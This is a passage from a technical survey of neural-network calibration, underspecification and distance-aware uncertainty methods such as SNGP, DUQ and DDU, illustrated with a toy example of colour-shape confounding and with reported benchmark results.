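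where $\hat{Y}$ is the class the network predicts, $Y$ is the correct class and $\hat{P}$ is the network's confidence. Of the predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, 80% are right. The probability on the left depends on where the inputs come from, so a network can be calibrated on one source of images and not on another.

To estimate calibration from a finite sample, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, and perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number:

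$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a network classifies 100 held-out images and its predictions fall into two bins.

| Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 54 | 90% | 5 points too confident |
| 40 | 70% | 30 | 75% | 5 points too cautious |

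The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If one bin held all 100 images, its average confidence would be 85% and its accuracy 84%, so the ECE would be only 1 point. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of cancellation and shows that the choice of bins can make the same model look well or badly calibrated. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

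### Why the scores are identical

No choice of measure helps if two networks behave identically on the training source. Let $f$ and $g$ be two predictors that give the same class probabilities for every input the source can produce. They may differ on any other input. Take any held-out sample $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ from that source. Every $x_i$ is an input the source can produce, so $f(x_i)=g(x_i)$ for each one. The two lists of predictions and labels,

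$$(f(x_1),y_1),\dots,(f(x_n),y_n) \quad \text{and} \quad (g(x_1),y_1),\dots,(g(x_n),y_n),$$

are therefore the same list. Any statistic calculated from the list has the same value for both predictors, however large the sample is.

This covers accuracy, log loss (cross-entropy loss), the Brier score, the ECE with any choice of bins and the whole reliability diagram. It also covers scores for subgroups of the held-out images, such as large shapes or dark photographs, because each group contains the same images for both predictors.

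The three settings of the two-weight network in the introduction fit the training images equally well. They therefore also have the same ECE on held-out images, 1.8 percentage points. The setting that gives a red square a 50% probability of being A scores no better than the other two.

Separately trained networks rarely agree exactly on held-out data, but near agreement makes their scores almost identical. If two networks assign at least 99% probability to the correct label on every held-out image, both have 100% accuracy, a log loss of at most about 0.01 and an ECE of at most 1 point. The small differences that remain could come from one network training slightly longer.

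A network that is always right on this source but only 98% confident is slightly underconfident, so its calibration improves as its logits grow. Training that widens the logit gap from 4 to 10 reduces the held-out ECE from 1.8 percentage points to less than 0.005. If colour is the stronger feature, the same training also raises confidence on red squares.

The proof does not cover tests that use inputs from outside the source. Shah and colleagues could identify which feature a network used because their scrambling tests created combinations of features that never occurred in training. To do this, they had to know which features to scramble.

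### Errors after deployment

Suppose the labels meant shape, and 10% of the images in later use are decoupled, half of them red squares and half blue circles. The two-weight network, with colour three times as strong as shape and a gap of 10 on ordinary images, gets every decoupled image wrong. If the labels meant colour, the same outputs would be right on every image.

| | Held-out data | In use, if labels meant shape | In use, if labels meant colour |
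|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 99.995% | 99.993% | 99.993% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Log loss | 0.00005 | 0.80 | 0.00007 |
| ECE (percentage points) | 0.005 | 10 | 0.007 |

A log loss of 0.80 is worse than the 0.69 the network would get by always assigning 50% to each class. But a developer who monitored only the network's confidence would see it fall by about 0.003 percentage points, whether or not the network was making mistakes.

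The errors appear only when someone labels images from actual use. This need not take many labels. If 10% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 29 labelled images has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake, and if 1% are wrong, the same chance requires about 300 images. The labels must come from someone who knows the intended concept, since a person who also learned the task from red circles and blue squares might not know it either.

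Unlabelled images from actual use are not enough. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even a developer who knows everything about the training source, and how often each input occurs in the new setting, can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy there only if further assumptions determine the correct labels. For the coloured shapes, both ways of labelling a red square are consistent with everything the developer knows.

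Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method for estimating a network's accuracy in a new setting. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out examples above it equals the network's accuracy on those examples. The estimate is then the share of new, unlabelled examples above the same threshold. Across many kinds of change in the data, including image corruptions and new subpopulations, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Confidence therefore often carries information about errors on new data.

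For the two-weight network, however, held-out accuracy is 100%, so any threshold below 99.995% would fit. A threshold just below 99.995% excludes the decoupled images and gives an estimate of 90%, while one below 99.97% includes them and gives 100%. The 90% estimate is right if the labels meant shape, and the 100% estimate is right if they meant colour.

### Overconfidence that held-out data do reveal

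The best-known finding about calibration in neural networks concerns a different problem, confidence that exceeds accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy, giving it an ECE of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for LeNet.

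"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" linked poor calibration to larger networks, batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises the signals inside a network during training) and less weight decay. The paper's explanation is that a large network's confidence keeps growing after it has fitted the training examples, which makes it too confident about its mistakes on new photographs from the same source.

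Held-out labels reveal this overconfidence because the network gets some held-out images wrong. Guo and colleagues also used held-out data to correct most of it through temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number. This reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.3 points. They state that their methods assume the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

The error rate limits how much overconfidence held-out data can show. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so in any bin it can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. One of Guo and colleagues' networks misclassified only about 2% of photographs of house numbers, and its ECE on them was 0.4 percentage points before any correction. A network that makes no errors on held-out data, which is possible under complete confounding, cannot be overconfident on that data.

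Newer image classifiers are often underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in three recent architectures, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error of 9.4 points, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 3.8 points. On corrupted versions of the photographs, the newer models were less accurate but their calibration error fell, because confidence rose relative to accuracy and offset the initial underconfidence. A low calibration error on altered images can therefore come from two biases that cancel each other out.

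Several studies have compared the confidence that language models state in words with their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103, but five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence.

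A more recent model greatly overestimated its ability in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. For the 87 conjectures that remained after checks, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3%. It was more likely to resolve the conjectures to which it gave higher estimates. Selecting only conjectures with high estimates probably widened the gap, because it favours those whose difficulty the model had underestimated.

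The training method may contribute to such overconfidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which training on likelihood, the same principle as cross-entropy, tended to produce calibrated confidence, while training to maximise a reward produced overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticises researchers for often releasing models and benchmarks without measuring calibration. Routine measurement would expose this overconfidence, since the questions have checkable answers, but it would not expose concept ambiguity unless the questions included decoupled inputs.

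### Equal held-out scores and different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied how often predictors with equal held-out scores behave differently. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with similar held-out performance. This becomes a problem when those predictors behave differently on other data.

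Underspecification differs from cases in which a shortcut improves held-out accuracy. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they believe to be cancerous, and the marks can reflect information that the rest of the photograph lacks. The most accurate classifier for such photographs would use the ink. When the data are underspecified, a classifier that ignores the shortcut can score as well as one that uses it, but the scores give developers no reason to prefer it.

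For example, in an epidemic model, infections early in an outbreak grow at a rate of roughly $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately, just as the coloured shapes determine only the sum of the two weights. D'Amour and colleagues found values of $\beta$ and $D$ that fitted the early cases identically but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

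For ordinary image classification, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and other random choices in training. They then tested the networks on altered photographs.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
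| Photographs with severely altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

Accuracy on pixelated photographs varied 24 times as much as accuracy on ordinary ones. The researchers found no clear correlation between a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs and its accuracy on altered ones, so picking the network that did best on held-out data would not reliably have yielded a more robust one.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina, again varying only the random initialisation. The training photographs came from four types of camera. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration plots on each of those types but clearly different plots on a fifth type that neither had seen. The plots for the fifth type are noisy because they use only 287 photographs. But across all ten networks, the AUC also varied more on the fifth type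 than on the standard test set, and the researchers' test suggested that sample size alone did not explain the difference (p = 0.007).

In these examples nobody knows which features the networks used, and the features were probably not completely confounded. Another experiment measured reliance on a particular shortcut, gender stereotypes. The researchers trained 100 versions of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They measured how strongly each model's preference for "she" or "he" followed the actual share of women in a profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so models with almost the same accuracy relied on the stereotypes to different degrees.

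Repeated training can miss underspecification if every run makes the same choice, so D'Amour and colleagues treat variation between runs as a conservative indicator of underspecification. Scimeca and colleagues trained each architecture ten times, and every run favoured colour, although three other cues fitted the labels equally well.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines underspecification using the largest set of models that all have low training and validation error but nearly always disagree with each other on inputs from outside the training distribution. The degree of underspecification is the share of all available models that belong to this set, so the definition doesn't depend on repeated runs. It follows that performance on the training source can't be used to select a model for other inputs without further assumptions. The paper's method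 trains several models under a penalty that makes them sensitive to different features. This can show that the data allow more than one concept, but someone still has to choose between the models, using expert knowledge or data from outside the source.

Text classifiers can be well calibrated and still rely heavily on shortcuts. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned five language models on eight tasks. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if the words that most influenced it were also among those most strongly associated with the predicted label. On AG News, a news topic classification task, all five models had an ECE of about 1 point, and between 92% and 97% of their predictions relied on shortcuts by this definition.

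The definition is broad, since a word like "President" is often a legitimate clue that a story is about world affairs. Bihani and Rayz also conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results vary by task. On a dataset of hateful tweets, shortcut predictions were about as common as on AG News, but the ECE was between 36 and 48 points. A low ECE therefore neither ruled out shortcuts nor indicated them.

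### Calibration across several domains

Calibration can provide evidence about shortcuts if the training data come from several sources and the shortcut's relation to the label differs between them. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a 90% probability of illness to patients from two hospitals. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other, the classifier probably uses a feature whose relation to illness differs between the hospitals. Pooling the data could hide this, because the average is still 90%.

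They therefore require a classifier to be calibrated separately in each domain, where a domain is a single source of data, such as one hospital. In a variation on the coloured shapes, suppose that colour matches the label in 90% of the images in one domain and 80% in another, while shape matches it in 75% of the images in both.

| Rule | Accuracy in first domain | Accuracy in second domain | Confidence that is calibrated in both |
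|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% | 80% | None |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The colour rule is more accurate in both domains, so standard training would favour it. But no single confidence level calibrates it in both, whereas the shape rule can be calibrated everywhere. In a new domain where colour matched the label only 10% of the time, the shape rule would still be right 75% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't select the shape rule, because a classifier that ignores the image and always gives 50% is also calibrated when half the images belong to each class. Wald and colleagues therefore combine the calibration requirement with an ordinary loss that rewards accuracy.

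They proved a more general result for linear classifiers. Each domain has the same stable features, plus $d$ features whose relation to the label can change between domains. All the features follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves) within each class. If there are more than $2d$ training domains and their differences are varied enough (the domains are in "general position"), any linear classifier calibrated in all of them must give the $d$ unstable features zero weight.

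The approach also worked in practice with deep networks. Wald and colleagues took networks already trained in the standard way and fine-tuned their top layers with a penalty for calibration error in each training domain. Accuracy at recognising tumours in tissue from an unseen hospital rose from 66.7% to 75.8%. In a task that used satellite images to classify land use, accuracy in the worst-performing region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. Wald and colleagues describe the theory as a motivation rather than a full justification, because it covers only linear models and assumes unlimited data.

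This is the strongest reason to think calibration can help identify the intended concept, but it holds only if the relation between shortcut and label varies across domains. If colour matched the label 90% of the time in both domains, a rule that predicts from colour with 90% confidence would be calibrated in both.

Complete confounding is a special case of this failure. If every domain contains only red circles labelled A and blue squares labelled B, the colour rule and the shape rule are both always right, and both are calibrated with confidence near 100%. The proof about identical scores applies to each domain separately. The domains may differ in lighting, camera or the proportion of red circles, but the two rules still agree on every image. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) connects performance on new sources to multicalibration,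 which requires calibration in many overlapping groups of images. Multicalibration would not help here, because regrouping the same images does not add any on which the rules disagree, such as a red square.

The theorem by Wald and colleagues does not contradict this. It assumes Gaussian features, which can take any value in either class, so every combination of features can occur in every domain and complete confounding is impossible. The theorem also states that domains fail to be in general position only in exceptional cases, which would have zero probability if someone picked domains at random from all possible ones. But developers do not pick hospitals this way. If every hospital drained collapsed lungs before taking the X-ray, the drain would predict the diagnosis in all of them, and adding more hospitals would not change that.

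If shape is fully reliable and at least one domain contains labelled red squares, accuracy alone favours the shape rule. Calibration across domains helps most when the intended feature is unreliable, as in the example where shape matches the label only 75% of the time.

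## Distance from the training data and feature collapse

One way to make a network less certain about a red square, without using labelled red squares, is to increase its uncertainty as inputs get further from the training data. Researchers developed this approach largely to fix a different problem, which is that a network can grow more confident as inputs move away from its training examples.

### Overconfidence far from the data

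Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost any network built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The points where units switch between these two states divide the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region no unit switches, so each logit is a single linear function of the input plus a constant.

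Now multiply every number in an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. The inputs $\alpha x$ lie along a ray. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region never comes back to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is

$$\alpha\,\langle v_k - v_j,\, x\rangle + (a_k - a_j)$$

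where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the weights and the constant for class $k$ in that region. The first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the second stays fixed, so the confidence approaches 100%. The proof needs the classes to have different weights in the region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

The two-weight network has a single region. If the gap on a red square is 8, doubling the strength of both features raises the gap to 16 and confidence from 99.97% to over 99.9999%.

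Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested it by scaling up images of random noise until a network classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, ordinary networks still classified at least 98.7% of them with over 95% confidence.

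They also trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value. On photographs of house numbers it fell from 80.0% to 26.3%. But on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10, it stayed at 76.4%. A red square also looks much like the training images, so training a network to be less confident on noise would probably not lower its confidence on red squares.

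### What distance-aware uncertainty means

Distance-aware uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training data. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, define a model as distance aware if some measure of its uncertainty, $u(x)$, satisfies

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x)\big), \qquad d(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert^2$$

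where $v$ is a monotonic function and the average runs over training inputs $x'$.

The justification is a worst-case argument. Suppose an opponent chooses the true label probabilities for every input outside the training domain to make the model's Brier score as bad as possible. The best response is to trust the model inside the domain and give all classes equal probability outside it. If red squares count as outside, the model should give A a probability of 50%, just as a cautious reader of the labels would.

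Whether red squares count as outside the training data depends on the measure of distance. Each image can be written as (colour, shape), with red circles at (1, 1), blue squares at (−1, −1) and red squares at (1, −1). From a red circle, half the training images are at a squared distance of 0 and half at 8, so the average is 4. From a red square, every training image is at a squared distance of 4, so the average is the same. Under the definition as written, a red square is therefore no further from the training data than a red circle. A grey blob at (0, 0) would be closer than either, with an average of 2.

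In practice, the methods rely on nearby examples instead of this average. The standard model is a Gaussian process, which gives each input a predicted score and a variance that expresses uncertainty about the score. It uses a kernel, a function that sets how much one input reveals about another. Liu, Lin and colleagues use

$$k(h, h') = e^{-\lVert h - h' \rVert^2/2}$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the network's internal representations of the two inputs. The kernel equals 1 for identical representations and about 0.14 at a distance of 2. Far from all training examples, the variance returns to its starting value of 1 and the score to zero.

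Suppose the representation is (colour, shape), the red circles have a score of +1, the blue squares have −1, and the labels contain no noise. The variance is then 0 on a red circle and 0.96 on a red square. The score on a red square is exactly 0 because the two classes have equal and opposite effects on it. The model is therefore as uncertain about red squares as it should be.

The result depends on the kernel's length scale, the distance over which data at one input still affects the prediction at another. Increasing it from 1 to 10 lowers the variance on a red square to 0.02.

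### Feature collapse

A Gaussian process can only use distances that the network's representation preserves. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues introduced the term "feature collapse" in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) for the mapping of unfamiliar inputs onto the representations of familiar ones. More generally, feature collapse means that clearly different inputs get nearly the same representation.

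A network that sorts by colour can represent each image by its colour alone:

$$h(\text{colour}, \text{shape}) = \text{colour}$$

A red circle and a red square then both have the representation 1, so the distance between them is 0. The Gaussian process has a variance of 0 on the red square and gives it the same score as a red circle. No method that uses only this representation can distinguish the two images. A representation that keeps both coordinates puts the red square at a distance of 2 from the nearest training image.

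Cross-entropy does not penalise this collapse, since shape adds nothing to accuracy on the training images. Some objectives actively reward it. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied deep kernel learning, in which a network and a Gaussian process train together. Its objective includes a complexity penalty,

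$$\log \lvert K + \sigma^2 I \rvert$$

where $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between training examples and $\sigma^2$ is the noise. This determinant is small when many examples have nearly the same representation, so training pushes them together. In their two-dimensional demonstration, an unconstrained network squashed the plane almost into a single line, and a point far from both classes landed on top of the training data.

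### How the methods keep distances

The remedies combine a constraint on the representation with an output that measures distance. The usual constraint is called bi-Lipschitz:

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit keeps small changes in an input from causing large changes in the representation.

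SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), the method that Liu, Lin and colleagues introduced, relies on residual networks. Each layer of such a network adds a correction to its input, $x + g(x)$, instead of replacing it. If the correction changes by at most a fraction $\alpha$ of any change in the input, it cannot cancel the change completely. After each training step, spectral normalisation scales down any weight matrix that could stretch a vector by more than a set amount. For a network with $L-1$ such layers, the theorem gives

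$$L_1 = (1-\alpha)^{L-1}, \qquad L_2 = (1+\alpha)^{L-1}$$

These limits are very loose. With 11 layers, a distance of 2 could still shrink to about 0.001 if $\alpha = 0.5$, or to $2 \times 10^{-11}$ if $\alpha = 0.9$. So the theorem alone does not guarantee that a deep network keeps a red square visibly apart from a red circle, though networks may preserve distances much better than the worst case.

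SNGP places an approximate Gaussian process, built from 1,024 random cosine functions, on top of this representation. It computes a variance for each logit and averages the softmax probabilities over the likely values of the logits, so a high variance brings the probabilities closer together. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer account of the method, describes the variance as proportional to distance from the training examples in the hidden space.

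DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), from the 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues, keeps one centroid per class, a running average of the representations of that class's training examples. For each class it computes

$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c h(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $e_c$ is the centroid, $W_c$ a learned matrix, $n$ the length of the centroid and $\sigma$ the length scale. It predicts the class with the highest $K_c$, and a low maximum means high uncertainty. Instead of spectral normalisation, DUQ adds a penalty during training whenever the gradient of the summed $K_c$ with respect to the input is much longer or shorter than 1.

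This penalty controls the length of the gradient but not its direction. The colour-only representation above has a gradient of length 1 everywhere and still does not encode shape. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty has no effect in directions at right angles to the gradient, and they call their explanation of why it helps speculative.

DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), introduced in 2021, combines spectral normalisation with a more faithful approximation of a Gaussian process. The approximation summarises the training set with a few learned reference points, and ten were enough for CIFAR-10. DUE lets each weight matrix stretch vectors by up to a factor of 3, the lowest cap that did not noticeably harm accuracy. At that setting, the theorem does not guarantee a lower limit on distances. The paper also notes that the steps that shrink an image inside the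 network are not bi-Lipschitz, so the uncertainty estimates have no guarantee.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simpler method, DDU. It trains an ordinary softmax network with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian distribution to the representations of each class. A low density under these distributions signals an unfamiliar input. DDU doesn't change the softmax output, so it could flag a red square as unfamiliar while the softmax confidence stayed at 99.97%.

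### Unfamiliarity without ambiguity

Even if a method preserves distances perfectly and raises an alarm on the red square, the alarm does not indicate that two concepts fit the training labels. To see why, we can add a third coordinate for lighting, which was 0 in every training image, and compare the red square with a red circle in unusual light.

| Image | Colour, shape, lighting | Distance to nearest training image | Gaussian process variance | Colour rule | Shape rule |
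|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary red circle | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | A | A |
| Red square | (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 0.96 | A | B |
| Red circle in unusual light | (1, 1, 2) | 2 | 0.98 | A | A |

The colour rule and the shape rule give the oddly lit circle the same label, yet its variance is slightly higher than the red square's. If DUQ had a representation that kept all three coordinates and a centroid on each class, it would give both images the same score.

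The Gaussian process's predicted scores differ slightly, at 0 for the red square and 0.14 for the oddly lit circle. That difference disappears if colour is three times as strong as shape, as in the two-weight network. Both images then have a score of 0.14 and a variance of 0.98, matching to at least seven decimal places.

DDU can separate a red square from a red circle in unusual lighting if the training images varied more in lighting than in shape. If lighting had a standard deviation of 1 among red circles and shape had one of 0.2, a change of 2 would be two standard deviations in lighting and ten in shape, so the red square would look much stranger. But DDU scales each change only by how much that feature varied in training, so a change in an irrelevant feature that hardly varied, such as the camera, would look just as strange as the change in shape.

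Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty using a classifier whose label depends on one number, $x_1$, and not on a second number, $x_2$. Both are usually near zero, but the classifier then receives $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1000$. A doctor would want to know about the unusual value if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but the classifier is right to ignore it if $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data do not indicate which case applies.

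In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to feature-based detectors, which treat distance in feature space as if it meant that an input came from outside the training distribution. They argue that larger models and more data do not correct the resulting errors.

Distance from the training data differs from epistemic uncertainty, which concerns which hypothesis is right and should shrink with suitable data. Suppose someone adds red squares labelled B to the training set. This rules out colour, so a blue circle should now be an A unless the rule is more complicated, such as "red and circular". But the blue circle is still at a distance of 2 from the nearest training image. If the representation stays the same, the circle's variance falls only from 0.9640 to 0.9637, and its score rises from 0 to 0.02. A network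 could change its representation after training on the new labels, but the distance calculation itself makes almost no use of what they reveal about the concept.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, ranks SNGP among the strongest single-network methods but describes a related limit. SNGP represents uncertainty about the last layer, given one learned representation. According to the review, it does not capture uncertainty between modes, which are separate groups of solutions that fit the data. A network that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape would normally belong to different modes.

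### Benchmark results

Most tests of these methods train a network on one collection of images and check whether its uncertainty ranks images from another collection above its own test images. The table gives the AUC for each method. The house-number and CIFAR-100 results come from Mukhoti and colleagues. The last column comes from *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021), which instead tests whether uncertainty ranks the network's wrong answers above its right ones on corrupted versions of the familiar photographs.

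| Method, trained on CIFAR-10 | Detects house numbers | Detects CIFAR-100 | Detects its own errors on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.782 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.773 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.833 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.673 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.850 |

DDU was the best single network at detecting unfamiliar images but the worst at detecting its own errors. When Postels and colleagues varied the weather and time of day in a driving simulator, DDU's AUC for detecting errors was 0.467, which is below chance, compared with 0.854 for a standard network. They conclude that developers who need uncertainty that tracks mistakes should not rely purely on distance or density in feature space. SNGP did better, which they connect with its use of the predicted probabilities. They describe SNGP as consistently better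 than the standard network, although the two performed almost equally in the driving simulator.

Constraining the representation helps a model detect unfamiliar images. In the DUE paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues, one kind of deep kernel learning distinguished house numbers from CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 0.498 without the constraint, which is about chance, and 0.959 with it. The two networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole gain. DUQ's gradient penalty raised its AUC on the same task from 0.861 to 0.927, while its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2% to 93.2%.

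SNGP combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process, and both are needed to improve calibration. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, Liu, Lin and colleagues measured a calibration error of 15.3 percentage points for a standard network, 17.8 with spectral normalisation alone and 17.5 with the Gaussian process alone. Using both reduced the error to 9.0, close to the 8.7 of an ensemble of ten networks.

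The gains shrink when the unfamiliar images are harder. Mukhoti and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet against ImageNet-O, a set of difficult photographs of objects outside the training classes. A standard ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.507, and DDU had 0.594.

Postels and colleagues found no tendency for stronger constraints to give better uncertainty on rotated handwritten digits, as would be expected if these methods worked because they preserve distance. For DUQ, a stronger penalty went with a worse ranking of errors (a correlation of −0.83). They suspect the problem is the measure of distance, because spectral normalisation controls straight-line distance between lists of pixel values, which means little for images. Liu, Lin and colleagues argue, however, that the upper and lower limits together usually preserve meaningful distances, because the upper limit makes a network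 less sensitive to meaningless changes in pixels.

The coloured shapes give some support to Postels and colleagues. Turning a red circle into a centred red square of the same area changes about 18% as many pixels as the circle contains. Sliding the circle sideways by 7% of its diameter changes just as many. In pixel distance, an unimportant small movement is therefore as large as the change that decides the label. Convolutional networks tolerate small movements better than this figure implies, but their designers had to build in that tolerance.

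Simple tests of SNGP's distance awareness give conflicting results. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) found that SNGP's variance grew with distance from the data on a toy problem. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) left a gap in the middle of the training data and found that the uncertainty of SNGP and DUE did not widen there as an exact Gaussian process's does. In the gap, between 54% and 98% of their predictions violated their own error bounds. The DUE paper had already attributed a similar failure to SNGP's random functions. When the training set grew from a thousand examples to a million, SNGP's uncertainty inside a gap fell almost to its level next to the data. A red square lies in a gap of this kind, because its colour and its shape are both within the range of the training images.

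SNGP still has an advantage over density-based methods such as DDU in some applications. *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026) compared methods for predicting which particles stay on a stable path. In one configuration, DDU was unexpectedly uncertain about the stable region, while a variant of SNGP was uncertain near the boundary, where mistakes are more likely.

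### Familiar parts in new combinations

House numbers differ from photographs of animals in almost every way. But a red square combines a familiar colour with a familiar shape, so it is one of the harder cases that recent research on detection has begun to address.

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a classifier trained on images of dogs, wolves and foxes, often on grass. A cat on grass shares the background with the training images but belongs to none of the classes. The paper distinguishes this from a cat on a laptop, where both the animal and the background are new. The red square differs somewhat from both cases because it presumably belongs to A or B.

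Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that two common kinds of detector miss new combinations for different reasons. Detectors that examine small patches miss them because each patch looks like the training data. Detectors that summarise the whole image depend on a few prominent features, which the researchers attribute partly to the uneven learning that Pezeshki and colleagues described as gradient starvation. In their example, a network trained on baskets is shown a cup. The cup's body and handle both resemble parts of a basket, but the handle is in the wrong place. Their proposed detector divides an object into named parts, then compares the parts' appearance and arrangement with the training images. On a benchmark of similar bird species, it reduced false acceptances of unfamiliar images by about 55%. That result concerns subtle differences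 between species, so it provides little evidence about new combinations.

In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) use which objects appear together to detect out-of-distribution inputs. In their example, a dog and a shark appear in an ocean scene, and a standard network trained to recognize dogs but not sharks gives a confidence of 52.9% because it responds only to the dog. Their method splits the network's representation into several slots, predicts a class from each and checks whether that set of classes occurred together in training. This lowered the confidence to 20.8%. On ImageNet, the method's average AUC was 2.1 percentage points above the strongest competitor's with one pretrained network and 0.7 points above with another. The comparison did not include SNGP, DUQ or DDU.

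Neither approach transfers directly to the red square. Its colour and shape belong to one object with no separate parts, so there is no misplaced handle or second object to find. A developer could build a detector that reads colour and shape separately, but would first have to suspect that those two features mattered.

Such a detector would also flag combinations that the labels already settle. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) considers a set of portraits with blond men, non-blond men and non-blond women, but no blond women. If the labels record hair colour, gender can't be the concept, because blond and non-blond men have different labels. A blond woman is as new a combination as a red square, but the simplest concept that fits the labels already classifies her correctly.

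## Temperature scaling, label smoothing and mixup

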